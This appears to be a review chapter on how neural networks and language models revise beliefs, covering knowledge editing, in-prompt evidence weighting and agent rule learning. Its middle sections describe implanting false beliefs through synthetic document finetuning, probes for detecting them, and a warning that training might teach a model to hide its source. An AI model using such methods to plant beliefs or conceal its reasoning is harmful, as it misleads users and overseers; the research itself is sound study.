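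It is hard to tell in advance whether a network has lost plasticity. Wang and colleagues measure plasticity by the share of the remaining loss that a given number of training steps removes, so a fall from 2 to 1.5 counts the same as a fall from 0.2 to 0.15. Some researchers instead look at how varied the network's internal responses are, assuming that varied responses leave more to learn from. Wang and colleagues proved that this can mislead by constructing a network with highly varied responses that lacked the one distinction a new task required. Its gradient was exactly zero, so it could never learn the task, while a sufficiently large random network would almost certainly remove most of the loss in one step. Their alternative combines the strength of the gradient on the new task with how consistent it is from one batch of data to the next. In two standard tests, this was more reliable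 than earlier measures at ranking networks by their ability to learn.

Most evidence for loss of plasticity comes from abrupt changes, such as giving every image a new random label all at once. Liu and Mou point out that many real changes are slower. For example, the word "sick" came to mean "cool" while people still used it to mean "ill". To test whether the speed of change matters, they made the transitions gradual in four kinds of task sequence, two with images and two with text. In one, they gradually shifted the probability from the old label to all labels equally, and then to the new label. In another, they blended the old and new versions of each image. A more general method replaced a growing share of the old examples with new ones.

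Networks lost much less plasticity when the tasks changed gradually. Liu and Mou suggest that a sudden change in the data abruptly changes which weights give a low loss, which can leave the network stuck at a poor solution. If each change is small, the old weights are still close to a good solution, and gradient descent can follow it as it moves. They proved this only for small changes of a particular mathematical form, assuming that the network starts near a good solution and is trained with small enough steps. The experiments suggest that tests with abrupt changes overestimate how much plasticity a network would lose in a slowly changing world.

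Liu and Mou also recommend their methods for abrupt changes, with engineers phasing in the new data. This could delay an urgent correction. If North Bridge closed this morning, a planner trained this way would at first train mostly on reports that the bridge is open, so it would keep sending drivers there. Engineers could put the closure in the planner's prompt until training is complete.

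## Does a corrected fact change what follows from it?

Suppose a language model has learned that Ana Ruiz works for a bank in Madrid, that she lives in Madrid and that Tomás is her colleague. Engineers then correct one fact: she now works for a newspaper in Lisbon. Tomás is no longer her colleague, and she has probably moved, though she might work from home. Her birthplace and degree have not changed. The protective methods in earlier sections help preserve the birthplace and degree, but they don't help the model update the city and the colleague, for which the engineers have supplied no new answers.

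Researchers call this kind of correction knowledge editing or model editing, and they call its consequences for other facts ripple effects.

### What an edit leaves open

A new fact often doesn't determine what else should change. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of learning from a reliable source that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian or both citizens of a third country. The philosopher David Lewis proposed asking which of these possible worlds is most similar to the actual one, but often nobody can tell. Without an answer, nobody can judge whether the edited model is right about Obama's nationality.

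The right conclusion also depends on background beliefs. A model that represents most Lisbon journalists as working from home should be less sure that Ana has moved. A surprising answer after an edit may therefore come from a faulty revision or from an unusual background belief. Hase and colleagues knew of no editing study that accounted for background beliefs.

Even experts struggle to label what follows from a corrected fact. If a newly discovered species turns out to be a vertebrate, specialists may reasonably disagree about how likely it is to be venomous. If they form two opposed camps, the average of their estimates represents neither. A typical edit also lacks a source, since it consists only of a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in" and the new answer "London", with nothing to indicate whether the model should accept or doubt the claim. Tracing consequences also takes computation,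 and a system that traced all of them before acting would never pursue its other goals.

### A test against an exact reasoner

Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate the right answers. They took people, places and ten kinds of property from Wikidata, a public database, and made some properties depend on others. For example, where people studied affects their likely occupation. They generated 204 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of simple, partly noisy sentences about this world and trained a transformer with 83 million weights on them from scratch. The transformer memorised over 90 percent of the 100,000 true facts.

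They compared it with a Bayesian reasoner that counts sentences. Like the counting rule for coins, the reasoner starts with one imaginary observation of each possible answer. It treats an edit as a number of new observations, either 1,000 or the smallest number that raises the new fact's probability to 0.95. For a dependent property, it averages over the property on which it depends. In Ana's case:

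P(city) = Σ P(city | employer) × P(employer)

Suppose there are only two possible employers, and the reasoner has seen 20 sentences that place Ana at the bank and none that place her at the newspaper. The probability that she works at the newspaper is 1/22, or about 0.05. If 2 percent of the bank's staff and 90 percent of the newspaper's live in Lisbon, the probability that Ana lives there is 0.06. An edit that counts as 1,000 observations raises the newspaper's probability to 1,001/1,022, or 0.98, and the probability that she lives in Lisbon to 0.88. An edit that counts as one observation would raise the Lisbon probability only to 0.10. The edit would have to count as 398 observations to raise the newspaper's probability to 0.95.

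The researchers made their edits with a very small version of LoRA, which other studies had found competitive with specialised editing methods. The table covers the test cases in which the edit should have changed the dependent fact. Accuracy means agreement with the reasoner's answer.

| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| Accuracy on the dependent fact | 97% | 1% |
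| Accuracy on the same property of another subject | 91% | 90% |
| Average error in the dependent fact's probability | 0.34 | 0.59 |

The edits changed the facts they targeted and did little damage to facts about other subjects, but almost none of them changed the dependent fact. In one case, the researchers changed where a woman had studied, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model didn't make the inference. It also didn't connect the new sentence with the statement that the sentence "is true". Its violations of the rules for "not", "and" and "or" hardly changed, because it seems never to have learned what those words mean.

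Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better. Their reasoner is also an odd standard in that its formula infers a person's occupation entirely from their place of study, giving no weight to sentences in the training text that state the occupation directly. This suits their artificial world, where the place of study sets the odds for every such sentence. But in the real world, learning that an architect went to a different university is a poor reason to doubt that she is an architect.

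### Should a language model be coherent?

Criticising a model for inconsistency assumes that it should be consistent. Four of the same researchers examine this assumption in *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024). They start from the idea that a false belief is defective, but that nothing is wrong with imagining something false. The internal states of a network trained only to predict text are defective only if they predict it badly. Since that text contains contradictions, a network that reproduces them is doing what it was trained to do. Even a false world model would be adequate if it helped with prediction. On this view, such a network has no beliefs, and norms of coherence don't apply to it.

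Further training that rewards truthful answers can change this by making truth part of what the internal states are for. Contradictory beliefs cannot all be true, so a model whose internal states have that purpose should avoid them. Hofweber and colleagues concede that human raters reward answers they believe are true, which may not tie the training closely enough to the truth.

They extend the argument to credences, or degrees of belief. They define a model's credence in a claim by asking whether the claim is true and comparing the probabilities of assent and dissent:

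credence = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.8 that Ana lives in Lisbon and 0.4 that she doesn't, which add up to more than 1. The Brier score adds up the squared distance of each credence from 1 if the claim is true or 0 if it is false, so lower is better. The model scores 0.20 if she lives there and 1.00 if she doesn't. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 would score better in both cases, at 0.18 and 0.98. The philosopher James Joyce proved that any credences that break the rules of probability have an alternative that obeys them and scores better whatever the facts are.

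Hofweber and colleagues nevertheless deny that fine-tuning or editing is rational revision. A rational agent revises in response to evidence, and they find it unclear what would count as evidence for a language model. In their view, an engineer who edits a model changes it from outside. The norms of coherence still apply to the changed model, so if it was trained for truthfulness, it shouldn't list Ana as working at the newspaper and still include her among the bank's staff.

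A model could arguably learn from training documents much as people learn from testimony. Hase and colleagues doubt that ordinary training teaches a network to revise its beliefs, since the training text never changes. But they cite experiments by Krasheninnikov and colleagues as a sign that some such ability may exist. In those experiments, a model learned to make more use of definitions with a reliable tag. If models do have this ability, they should respond differently to good and bad evidence during training.

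### Rewriting a single association

Direct editing methods calculate a change to the weights instead of training on many examples. They treat part of the network as a memory in which a grid of weights W turns a subject's vector k into an output vector, from which later layers produce the answer. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) describes one such method, ROME, as finding the smallest change to W that turns k into a new output v. In its simplest form, the change is

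ΔW = (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k)

As with gradient descent, the edit affects other subjects only to the extent that their vectors overlap with k.

This is minimal change applied to weights, which helps explain why the edit doesn't update what follows from the new fact. The formula contains Ana's vector and the output that encodes her new employer, but nothing about Tomás and nothing that links employers to cities. A question about who works for the newspaper starts from the newspaper's vector, which the edit may barely change.

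RippleEdits, a test that Cohen and colleagues published in 2024, checks for such gaps. According to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), direct methods scored below 50 percent on average, and larger models did better. *SUIT* (2025) introduces a newer method and tests it on 100 edits about well-known subjects against MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts at once, and AlphaEdit, which restricts the change so that it interferes less with other stored facts.

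| What the test checks | In Ana's case | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other names for the subject | "A. Ruiz" works for the newspaper | 13.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Unrelated facts about the subject | Her birthplace is the same | 22.0% | 59.7% | 50.0% |
| Logical consequences | The newspaper's staff include Ana | 18.8% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
| Facts about the new answer | Her employer is in Lisbon | 25.6% | 48.2% | 49.7% |
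| Facts that lead to the subject | Her brother's sister works for the newspaper | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The newer methods made the edit hold when the subject was called by another name, but they barely improved accuracy on the edit's logical consequences. Small differences between methods mean little here. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that RippleEdits scores each method only on the edits that pass an initial check, so each method is tested on a different set of questions. In that study, the sets ranged from 18 to 99 edits.

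Ordinary fine-tuning has similar trouble with questions that chain two facts, such as which city Ana's employer is in. The model has to retrieve her employer, a newspaper, and then look up the newspaper's city. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) attributes the failure to fine-tuning storing the newspaper as an answer to output, when the second lookup needs it as an entity. When the researchers stored new facts in the form the lookup needs, the model chained them more often than facts it already knew.

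Engineers can also train a model on the consequences of a new fact. The method in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) embeds each new fact in a story, then has the model write questions that combine it with old facts. If McDonald's has a new chief executive, for example, one question is about the slogan of the company he leads. A filter removes questions that the model could answer without the new fact. Covering long chains of facts this way would take a lot of data. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) found that the number of training questions needed grows exponentially with the number of links, at least when the model answers without writing out its steps. With an amount of data that was enough for two links, the model did no better than guessing on three.

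### Training on a detailed false world

Synthetic document finetuning covers many consequences at once. Engineers have a language model write thousands of articles, textbook passages and news reports that all presuppose a chosen claim, and then train another model on them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared this method with prompting and direct editing, using 24 false claims in four grades of plausibility:

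| Grade | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022. |
| Subtle falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. |

For each claim, several paragraphs described a world in which it was true. These descriptions settled some questions that changing the fact alone leaves open, such as whether the length of a year would change if gravity weakened with the cube of distance.

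They then put one claim at a time into Llama 3.3 70B. For prompting, they had Anthropic's Claude write 20 persuasive instructions and used the most effective one. For direct editing, they split the description into single statements and applied AlphaEdit to them. For synthetic document finetuning, they trained the model with LoRA on 40,000 generated documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

Researchers tested how generally models applied false claims by asking questions that depended on a claim without mentioning it. For the claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery kitchen and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Claude judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers. Prompted models and models trained on documents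 both used the false claims widely, though much less for egregious claims in the practical tasks. Directly edited models mostly did not use them, and editing in more rephrasings of each statement did not consistently improve the results.

When the researchers challenged the claims, prompted models often abandoned them, while models trained on documents usually kept all but some egregious ones. In one test, the researchers told each model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. In others, they asked it to find the error in a text that supported the claim, or had Claude argue against the claim over four turns. Extra reasoning made little difference in Qwen3 32B, which reversed its position in at most 10 percent of its chains of reasoning.

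Slocum and colleagues also tested the models with probes, simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones using the network's internal activity. After document training or prompting, the probes mostly classified the false claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. The exceptions were again egregiously false claims.

In a harder test, the researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained new probes to pick out the false claims and tested each probe on a claim it had not seen. The probes caught most of the false claims but missed every one about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Detecting a false claim this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the synthetic documents used more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have relied on traces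 of that wording.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) similarly reports, from separate work, that the method sometimes fails to implant a belief, especially an implausible one.

### What made the documents effective

Slocum and colleagues varied the training documents to find out which features mattered. Models typically picked up a false belief after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens, though more documents continued to help with egregious claims. For plausible claims, repeating a small set of documents worked as well as writing new ones. For one egregious claim, a model trained repeatedly on 2,000 documents gave the false answer about 50 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent after the same amount of training on 40,000 different documents.

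The researchers kept the total at 40,000 training documents and changed how many different instructions they used to generate them. More variety had little effect on answers to direct questions about the claim but greatly improved answers to indirect ones. When every document paraphrased the same description, the models could repeat the claim but applied it less often elsewhere. This is the study's clearest evidence that how well a model applies a claim to related questions depends on what the training text covers.

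The apparent reliability of Slocum and colleagues' synthetic documents hardly affected what the models believed. Attributing the claims to famous institutions, invented ones or nobody made no difference, although replacing technical language with everyday words weakened belief on some tests. Li and colleagues' models, by contrast, preferred newspapers to social media. Their training data contained two conflicting accounts of each person, whereas Slocum and colleagues' documents all supported the same claim, so a preference between sources could have less effect.

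Warnings had little effect. The researchers put a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened the models' belief only in egregious claims. When asked, the models easily recognised that the labelled documents were false, but training on those documents still changed their answers. In another experiment, the researchers prevented this change by training on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend the claim was true. When they removed the instruction, the models stopped treating the claim as true.

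### Putting the fact in the prompt

Synthetic document finetuning requires a new training run for every set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to replace these runs with one. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, putting the relevant claim in a tagged field of the prompt before each document. They then filled the field with claims the model had not trained on. They wanted to study how models behave when they hold false beliefs, for example about whether someone is testing them.

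An answer counted as showing belief if it acted on the claim without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the share of such answers rose from 9 percent in the original model to 65 percent after training on 100 claims and 86 percent after 10,000. These test claims came from the same generator as the training claims. On claims from two public collections, the share rose from about 16 percent after 100 training claims to about 60 percent after 4,000.

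On questions about causes and rough estimates, the model did nearly as well as models trained separately on each claim, but it backed down more easily when users objected. Claims about recent events, which were among the easiest to implant in Slocum and colleagues' experiments, were now among the hardest. The model had no other knowledge of these events, so it tended to cite the prompt. A larger model with 27 billion weights acted on about 90 percent of the claims, but at most 20 percent of the time without citing the prompt, so it was mostly following the tag.

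Sutradhar and Roger used reinforcement learning to discourage citations, but warn that this may teach a model to hide its source without changing what it believes. They also looked for words such as "false" in the 8-billion-weight model's internal activity and found no more sign of them than with true facts. A cited source counts as a failure in the study of false beliefs, but it would be an advantage in a system that has to revise its own world model, because a user could check where the new claim came from.

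### Conservatism or failed revision?

A cautious reasoner should resist the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, because it conflicts with the orbits of the planets and centuries of measurement. If 40,000 documents supporting the claim were generated from one description, they provide far less evidence than 40,000 independent reports would. Suppose the reasoner gives the claim odds of one to a billion and treats the whole collection as a single report that is 100 times likelier if the claim is true. The odds then rise only to one to 10 million. Consistent with this reasoning, Slocum and colleagues found that the probability the original model gave to a false claim explained about 60 percent of the variation in how well training implanted it.

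But gradient descent would produce the same pattern without weighing any evidence, because a less probable answer needs a larger increase in probability to become the likely one. The resistant models are more informative. One trained on the gravity claim used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, then correctly identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it. A reasoner that had either kept its old belief or revised it would have treated the law the same way in both cases, so this looks more like an unfinished revision than a decision to keep the old belief.

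The results with warning labels give some support to each reading. The labels reduced the models' belief in egregious claims, as expected if a model considers both how unlikely a claim is and how unreliable its source is. But a reasoner who took the labels seriously would also have doubted the claim about Roman concrete, and the models accepted such claims almost as readily with the labels as without them.

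Testing models only on false claims also makes their resistance to new claims look like better judgement than it is. Hase and colleagues note that almost all tests of model editing replace true answers with false ones, and they cite an earlier finding that inserting falsehoods is easier than correcting a model's mistakes. If resistance came from good judgement about the truth, corrections should be easier. This comparison isn't decisive, because models tend to make mistakes on harder questions. A better test would train models on true claims to which they assign low probability, and vary the number of independent sources while keeping the number of documents the same. If a model's resistance is sound, it should accept a claim more readily when the documents come from independent sources than when they are copies of one another.

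## How much weight do language models give to evidence in the prompt?

A correction in the prompt can change a language model's predictions without any training. Most current models predict each word by combining information from all the earlier words, a process called attention, so one sentence about the closed bridge can influence every later prediction about it.

### Trained knowledge against the prompt

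When the prompt contradicts what a model learned in training, the model should not automatically trust either one. A planner's training data about North Bridge end at some date, so a city closure notice dated this morning should outweigh thousands of older pages that describe the bridge as open. But if an anonymous message claims that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model should trust its training, because no recent event could have made the claim true.

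We can calculate the right weight for evidence from coin tosses. If a model's expectation from training carries as much weight as w₀ tosses, and the prompt shows m tosses, then the prompt should get m/(w₀ + m) of the weight in the prediction. Under the counting rule from an earlier section, w₀ is 2, so 16 tosses should get 89 percent.

In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li and colleagues measured w₀ in several open models by asking how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses. Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model with 27 billion parameters, answered as though w₀ were 6.8, so 16 tosses would determine 70 percent of its estimate. For Llama 3.1 8B, w₀ was 887, so the same number of tosses would determine 2 percent. But when the same Llama model had to continue the sequence of tosses instead of stating an estimate, w₀ was 14 and the share rose to 53 percent. How much weight a model gives to evidence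 in its prompt therefore depends on what it is asked to do with that evidence.

### What are 64 tosses worth?

The main experiment tested how firmly models hold a belief that came from the prompt. Li and colleagues gave nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion weights, either a record of 64 tosses in order or a summary of the counts, such as 48 heads and 16 tails. For an ideal reasoner, these are the same evidence. Each model then saw 16 new tosses and gave its estimate. Across many such trials, the researchers fitted the equation

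p = c + aπ + Sκ

where p is the final estimate, π is the share of heads in the old tosses, κ is the share in the new ones and c is a constant. The slopes a and S measure how strongly the estimate depends on the old and new evidence. With m new tosses, the weight of the old belief is

w = m a/S

For an ideal reasoner with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, the slopes a and S are 64/82 and 16/82. Their ratio is 4, and multiplying it by the 16 new tosses gives a weight of 64. If a model shrinks all its estimates towards one half, both slopes shrink by the same factor, so the weight stays the same.

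The table shows how much weight the models gave the 64 tosses when they answered without reasoning first. The researchers asked them for either the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or the probability that the next toss would be heads.

| Model | Record, expected number | Summary, expected number | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25 | 65 | 21 | 22 |
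| Qwen3 8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46 | 52 | 21 | 13 |
| Qwen3 32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | no usable answer | no usable answer | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3 235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The models weighted 64 tosses given as a record like 20 to 53 tosses, and 64 given as a summary like 9 to 151. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. These errors can change a prediction considerably. In the earlier example, with 48 heads in 64 old tosses and 4 in 16 new ones, the correct estimate was 0.65. Giving the old tosses a weight of 9 would lower it to 0.43, and a weight of 151 would raise it to 0.70.

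Two models, or one model on two occasions, can therefore make the same prediction and still hold different beliefs. Li and colleagues showed this by selecting records and summaries after which a model's estimates for the next toss differed by at most 0.02, then adding the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six models they tested this way, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In Qwen3.8 27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after a record as after a summary, and in Qwen3 32B it moved about the same distance after either.

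The layout of the prompt also affects how much weight models give to new evidence. When the 16 new tosses were on a separate line, three models shifted their prediction of the next toss about two to four times as far as an ideal reasoner would. When the same tosses followed the old record on the same line, they had no effect on Llama 3.1 8B's prediction and almost none on Qwen3 8B's.

The models also handled testimony unevenly. In one test, a source stated the coin's probability of heads, and the prompt gave the source's past accuracy as either 95 or 55 percent. A careful reasoner would discount the unreliable source from the start and abandon its claim once the tosses contradicted it. Of the six models, only Qwen3 32B did both. After 16 tosses, it retained 83 percent of the reliable source's influence and 45 percent of the unreliable one's.

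### Counting the evidence aloud

Li and colleagues explain this by proposing that the models keep no running count of the evidence. Each time a model answers, it recomputes its belief from the text, and a different question or layout changes how it uses that text. When the researchers blocked Llama 3.1 8B from accessing the first 48 of 64 tosses as it answered, its belief lost about 70 percent of its weight, even though the model had processed the last 16 tosses with access to the earlier ones.

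A second test used steering, which adds a pattern to a network's internal activity, instead of changing the text. Steering made two 8-billion-weight models predict what they would have predicted after a different record of tosses. Sixteen new tosses then removed at least three quarters of the effect, whereas an unrelated passage about a library left it in place. Qwen3.8 27B, however, kept the implanted belief about as well as an ordinary one. Most of its layers carry a running internal summary forward instead of looking back at every word. This design may explain the difference, but the comparison included only one such model.

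Writing out the counts largely solved the problem. When three of the Qwen models reasoned before answering, they listed the old heads and tails, added the new ones and calculated from the total. They then gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses, whether the prompt presented them as a record or as a summary. When the models miscounted, their answers still matched the totals they had written.

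The researchers also tested three commercial models. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave a summary and its record each a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of its record. Claude's reasoning step can't be switched off, and the replies alone don't show how any of the three models reached its answer.

These results matter for AI agents, which often replace a long history with a short summary to save space. Even a summary with the right counts may lead an agent to revise its beliefs too little or too much, and no single correction factor would fix both errors. However, the evidence comes only from coin tosses, where a few numbers contain all the relevant information.

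### Weighing scientific results

Experiments vary in quality and relevance, so they are harder to weigh than coin tosses. For *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Igoe, Grand and colleagues built 96,000 cases from published data on cancer drugs, the genes that cancer cells depend on, and genetic variants linked to human traits. Each case states a hypothesis, for example that a drug lowers a gene's activity in a certain type of cancer cell. The model then sees up to 16 related results, one at a time, and gives a new probability for the hypothesis after each.

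The models generally raised their estimates after supporting results and lowered them after contrary ones, but the changes were too large. The researchers compared each change in a model's log odds with how often such hypotheses turned out to be true. This gives a slope, β, which is 1 if the updates are the right size on average and below 1 if they are too large. The lowest value was 0.13, for the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B when it answered without reasoning.

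At that value, a result that multiplies the model's odds by 10 should multiply them by only 10^0.13, or about 1.35. Starting from even odds, the model would move to a probability of 0.91 when the evidence supports only 0.57. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two commercial models from 2026, also overreacted, though less severely. The coin records also suggest overreaction, because a model that treats 64 old tosses as 20 gives each new toss about three times its proper weight.

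The models sometimes overvalued weakly relevant results. In the drug cases, Claude Opus 5 gave more weight to summaries of activity across all genes than to direct measurements of particular genes. All the models gave too little weight to results for other drugs that work the same way.

To correct the size of the updates, Igoe and colleagues trained the Qwen model with a reward of 1 − (p − θ)², where p is the stated probability and θ is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. If a fraction q of similar hypotheses are true, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope is 2(p − q), so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating q. Training raised β to 0.89, and the trained model was the only one whose margin of error for β included 1.

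The researchers trained the model themselves on the same kinds of data as the test. A version trained on two of the three fields and tested on the third still gave realistic probabilities, but was much worse at telling true hypotheses from false ones. Another version made the best forecasts overall but had a β of only 0.41, so good forecasts don't guarantee that a model updates by the right amount.

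### Revision or drift?

A prompt can also put pressure on a model without supplying evidence. Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026), in *BeliefShift*, distinguish revision, which new evidence causes, from drift, in which an opinion shifts during a conversation without anyone offering a new reason. They worry that an assistant may reinforce or gradually change its users' opinions. The distinction applies equally to a model's own beliefs. If a driver tells the route planner that he has just crossed North Bridge, the planner has some reason to doubt the closure. It should keep its answer if he only repeats that the bridge must be open.

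The researchers wrote or generated 2,400 series of conversations about health, politics, personal values and products. Each ran for 10 to 50 sessions. In some sessions the simulated user encountered new evidence, and in others the conversation invited a change of mind without new evidence. Seven models read the transcripts and estimated the user's views. The evidence sensitivity index is the share of evidence sessions in which a model noticeably changed its estimate, minus the same share for no-evidence sessions. A model that changed its estimate in 70 percent of evidence sessions and 20 percent of no-evidence sessions would score 0.50.

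Scores ranged from 0.14 for Llama 3 8B with only the current session in its prompt to 0.63 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five relevant earlier sessions added. Every model therefore responded more to evidence than to its absence, and earlier sessions raised every model's score. All seven models are from 2024 or earlier. The index measures how well they follow someone else's beliefs, which may not predict how they revise their own.

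Myakala and colleagues also report that models that follow real changes of mind well are poor at resisting drift. This finding is less secure because it relies on a drift score whose printed formula gives a perfect 1 whenever the user's belief doesn't change, no matter what the model does.

### Storing the reasons for a belief

A model can't reliably distinguish evidence from repetition if its prompt contains only conclusions. A written record can also store the reasons for those conclusions. In 1979, Jon Doyle described a program that keeps such a record, called a truth maintenance system. Almeida and Casals explain that these systems use the recorded links between beliefs to work out what to believe after a change.

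Suppose the planner stores the belief that bus 12 will be ten minutes late. It also stores the two supports this belief needs: North Bridge is closed, and bus 12 detours over South Bridge whenever North Bridge is closed. When North Bridge reopens, the planner withdraws the closure and then the belief about the delay, which depended on it. If a second chain of reasons, such as one starting from a driver shortage, also supported the belief, the planner would keep it.

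Knowledge editing failed to do this with the invented Ana Ruiz, who moved from a bank to a newspaper. If the record had listed her job at the bank as the reason for believing that Tomás was her colleague, correcting the job would also have removed the belief about Tomás. But links between beliefs and their reasons don't determine which belief to give up when two well-supported ones conflict, and a system can follow only the links that someone has recorded.

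### Rules with evidence attached

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to an AI agent's beliefs about how its surroundings work. The language model's weights never change, and the agent keeps a separate list of rules of the form "if condition C holds and the agent does A, then Y happens". With each rule, the agent stores the range of cases in which it has held, a way to test it and a log of the evidence.

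The agent proposes a rule when an outcome contradicts its prediction, or when it lacks information that would affect its next decision. The observation that prompted a rule can't be used to validate it. The rule must pass a set number of independent tests, in different episodes and with different objects, before the agent can use it in a plan. When a counterexample appears, the agent first narrows the rule to the cases that the remaining evidence supports. If too little evidence remains, the agent stops using the rule but keeps it on file, so later evidence can restore it. The agent retires the rule if repeated counterexamples leave it with no support.

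In one example from ALFWorld, a text game set in a household, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a cabinet. It was holding the mug at a countertop across the kitchen from the fridge. A version of the system without learned rules predicted that the command to cool the mug would work from there. The game replied that nothing happened, and the agent did not recover within its 50 decisions. The full system had already learned from bread and lettuce that it must stand at the open fridge, and it finished in ten.

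The table compares success rates on ALFWorld for the version with learned rules, the version without them, and WorldEvolver, an earlier system that also learns from failed predictions. In some runs, every agent also had a memory of past actions and their results.

| Language model and setting | No learned rules | WorldEvolver | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no memory | 42.5% | 35.1% | 66.4% |
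| GPT-5.4, no memory | 44.8% | 61.9% | 76.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, memory | 57.5% | 59.0% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.4, memory | 55.2% | 72.4% | 76.9% |

The rules helped in every setting, but their lead over WorldEvolver with GPT-5.4 shrank from 14 points to under 5 when both had a memory. A plain record of events therefore provides some of the same information as the rules.

A second test used MiniGrid, a simple game of rooms and doors, and changed a rule without notice. For the first 20 episodes a blue key opened the door, and after that a green one did. A red key that matched the door never worked. In the variant with the most unusual rules, EvoBelief solved 62 percent of episodes before the change and 95 percent after it, partly because it was still learning at the start. The version without learned rules solved none. On fresh sequences, EvoBelief solved 70 percent and the version without learned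 rules solved 1 percent.

Each experiment to test a rule uses some of the agent's limited budget of actions for the task, although on ALFWorld the rules saved more decisions than they took to test. Without deliberate experiments, the agent did no better on MiniGrid than the version without rules. The games also suit the method because the same action in the same situation usually has the same result. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a noisy world would require statistical tests instead of fixed counts, and that some real experiments would be dangerous or irreversible.

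### Refusing and delaying a surprising claim

A robot's map faces conflicts of another kind, because one of its sources can be confidently wrong. Heckman, Biggie and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Consistency Between Foundation-Model Evidence and Geometric Perception in Persistent Robotic Maps*, studied maps that combine claims from a vision-language model, which names objects in camera images, with a second channel that measures and classifies the scene and whose error rates are better known. Their system has three safeguards:

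- It adjusts the vision-language model's confidence according to how often similar claims have proved right.
- It refuses any claim that contradicts what the second channel reports at that moment. The refused claim stays out even if later observations support it, although new claims can still enter.
- It puts a claim in quarantine if accepting it would change the stored belief by more than 0.5 nats of KL divergence. Support within ten steps releases the claim, and contrary evidence discards it. If neither arrives, it enters at a quarter of its weight.

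The refusal rule compares each claim with current perception rather than with the map, so it protects the map from a bad source without shielding old beliefs from revision. If a parked car has left, the second channel no longer reports it, and the map can change.

The researchers tested the system on street scenes by measuring the overlap between the map and the actual scene, where 1 is perfect. With the refusal rule, the average for cars, pedestrians and traffic signs was 0.52, compared with 0.18 for calibration alone and 0.24 for the best older method. But the second channel in this test was the dataset's own correct labels, which were also used to score the maps. When ordinary image-recognition software replaced those labels, the overlap was 0.44. The system refuses correct claims when the second channel is wrong, and most of the loss came from traffic signs, which the software often missed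 or misidentified.

Heckman and colleagues didn't test the quarantine separately, but their settings suggest that it rarely catches anything except the first strong claim against a belief that nothing has yet contradicted. The map stores each belief as two counts, for and against, which both start at 1, and each claim adds at most 1 to the two combined. After nine full claims for a traffic sign and none against, the counts are 10 and 1. A full contrary claim would then change the belief by 0.53 nats and go into quarantine. If the map had already accepted one contrary claim, the next would change the belief by only 0.23 nats and enter the map at once.

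The system logs every claim it accepts, along with the amount the claim added to each count. If a claim later turns out to be false, the system can subtract those amounts, as a truth maintenance system would withdraw support for a belief.

### What is left to the network

Using these records still requires judgement. EvoBelief can test only the rules that the agent proposes, and its log is only as accurate as the agent's interpretation of what happened. The robot's map relies on a table of which labels contradict each other, and on the assumption that the second channel should be trusted in every conflict. Neither system can detect that two sources share an origin unless someone has recorded it.

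If a system copies its recorded evidence into a prompt and asks the language model for an answer, the model may weigh 64 observations as if there were 9 or 151. EvoBelief avoids this in the household and MiniGrid games by using ordinary program code to check whether a rule applies and change the predicted outcome. The robot likewise uses a formula to update the counts in its map. For evidence that doesn't reduce to counts or simple rules, such as the scientific results, the system still relies on the language model to weigh each item.
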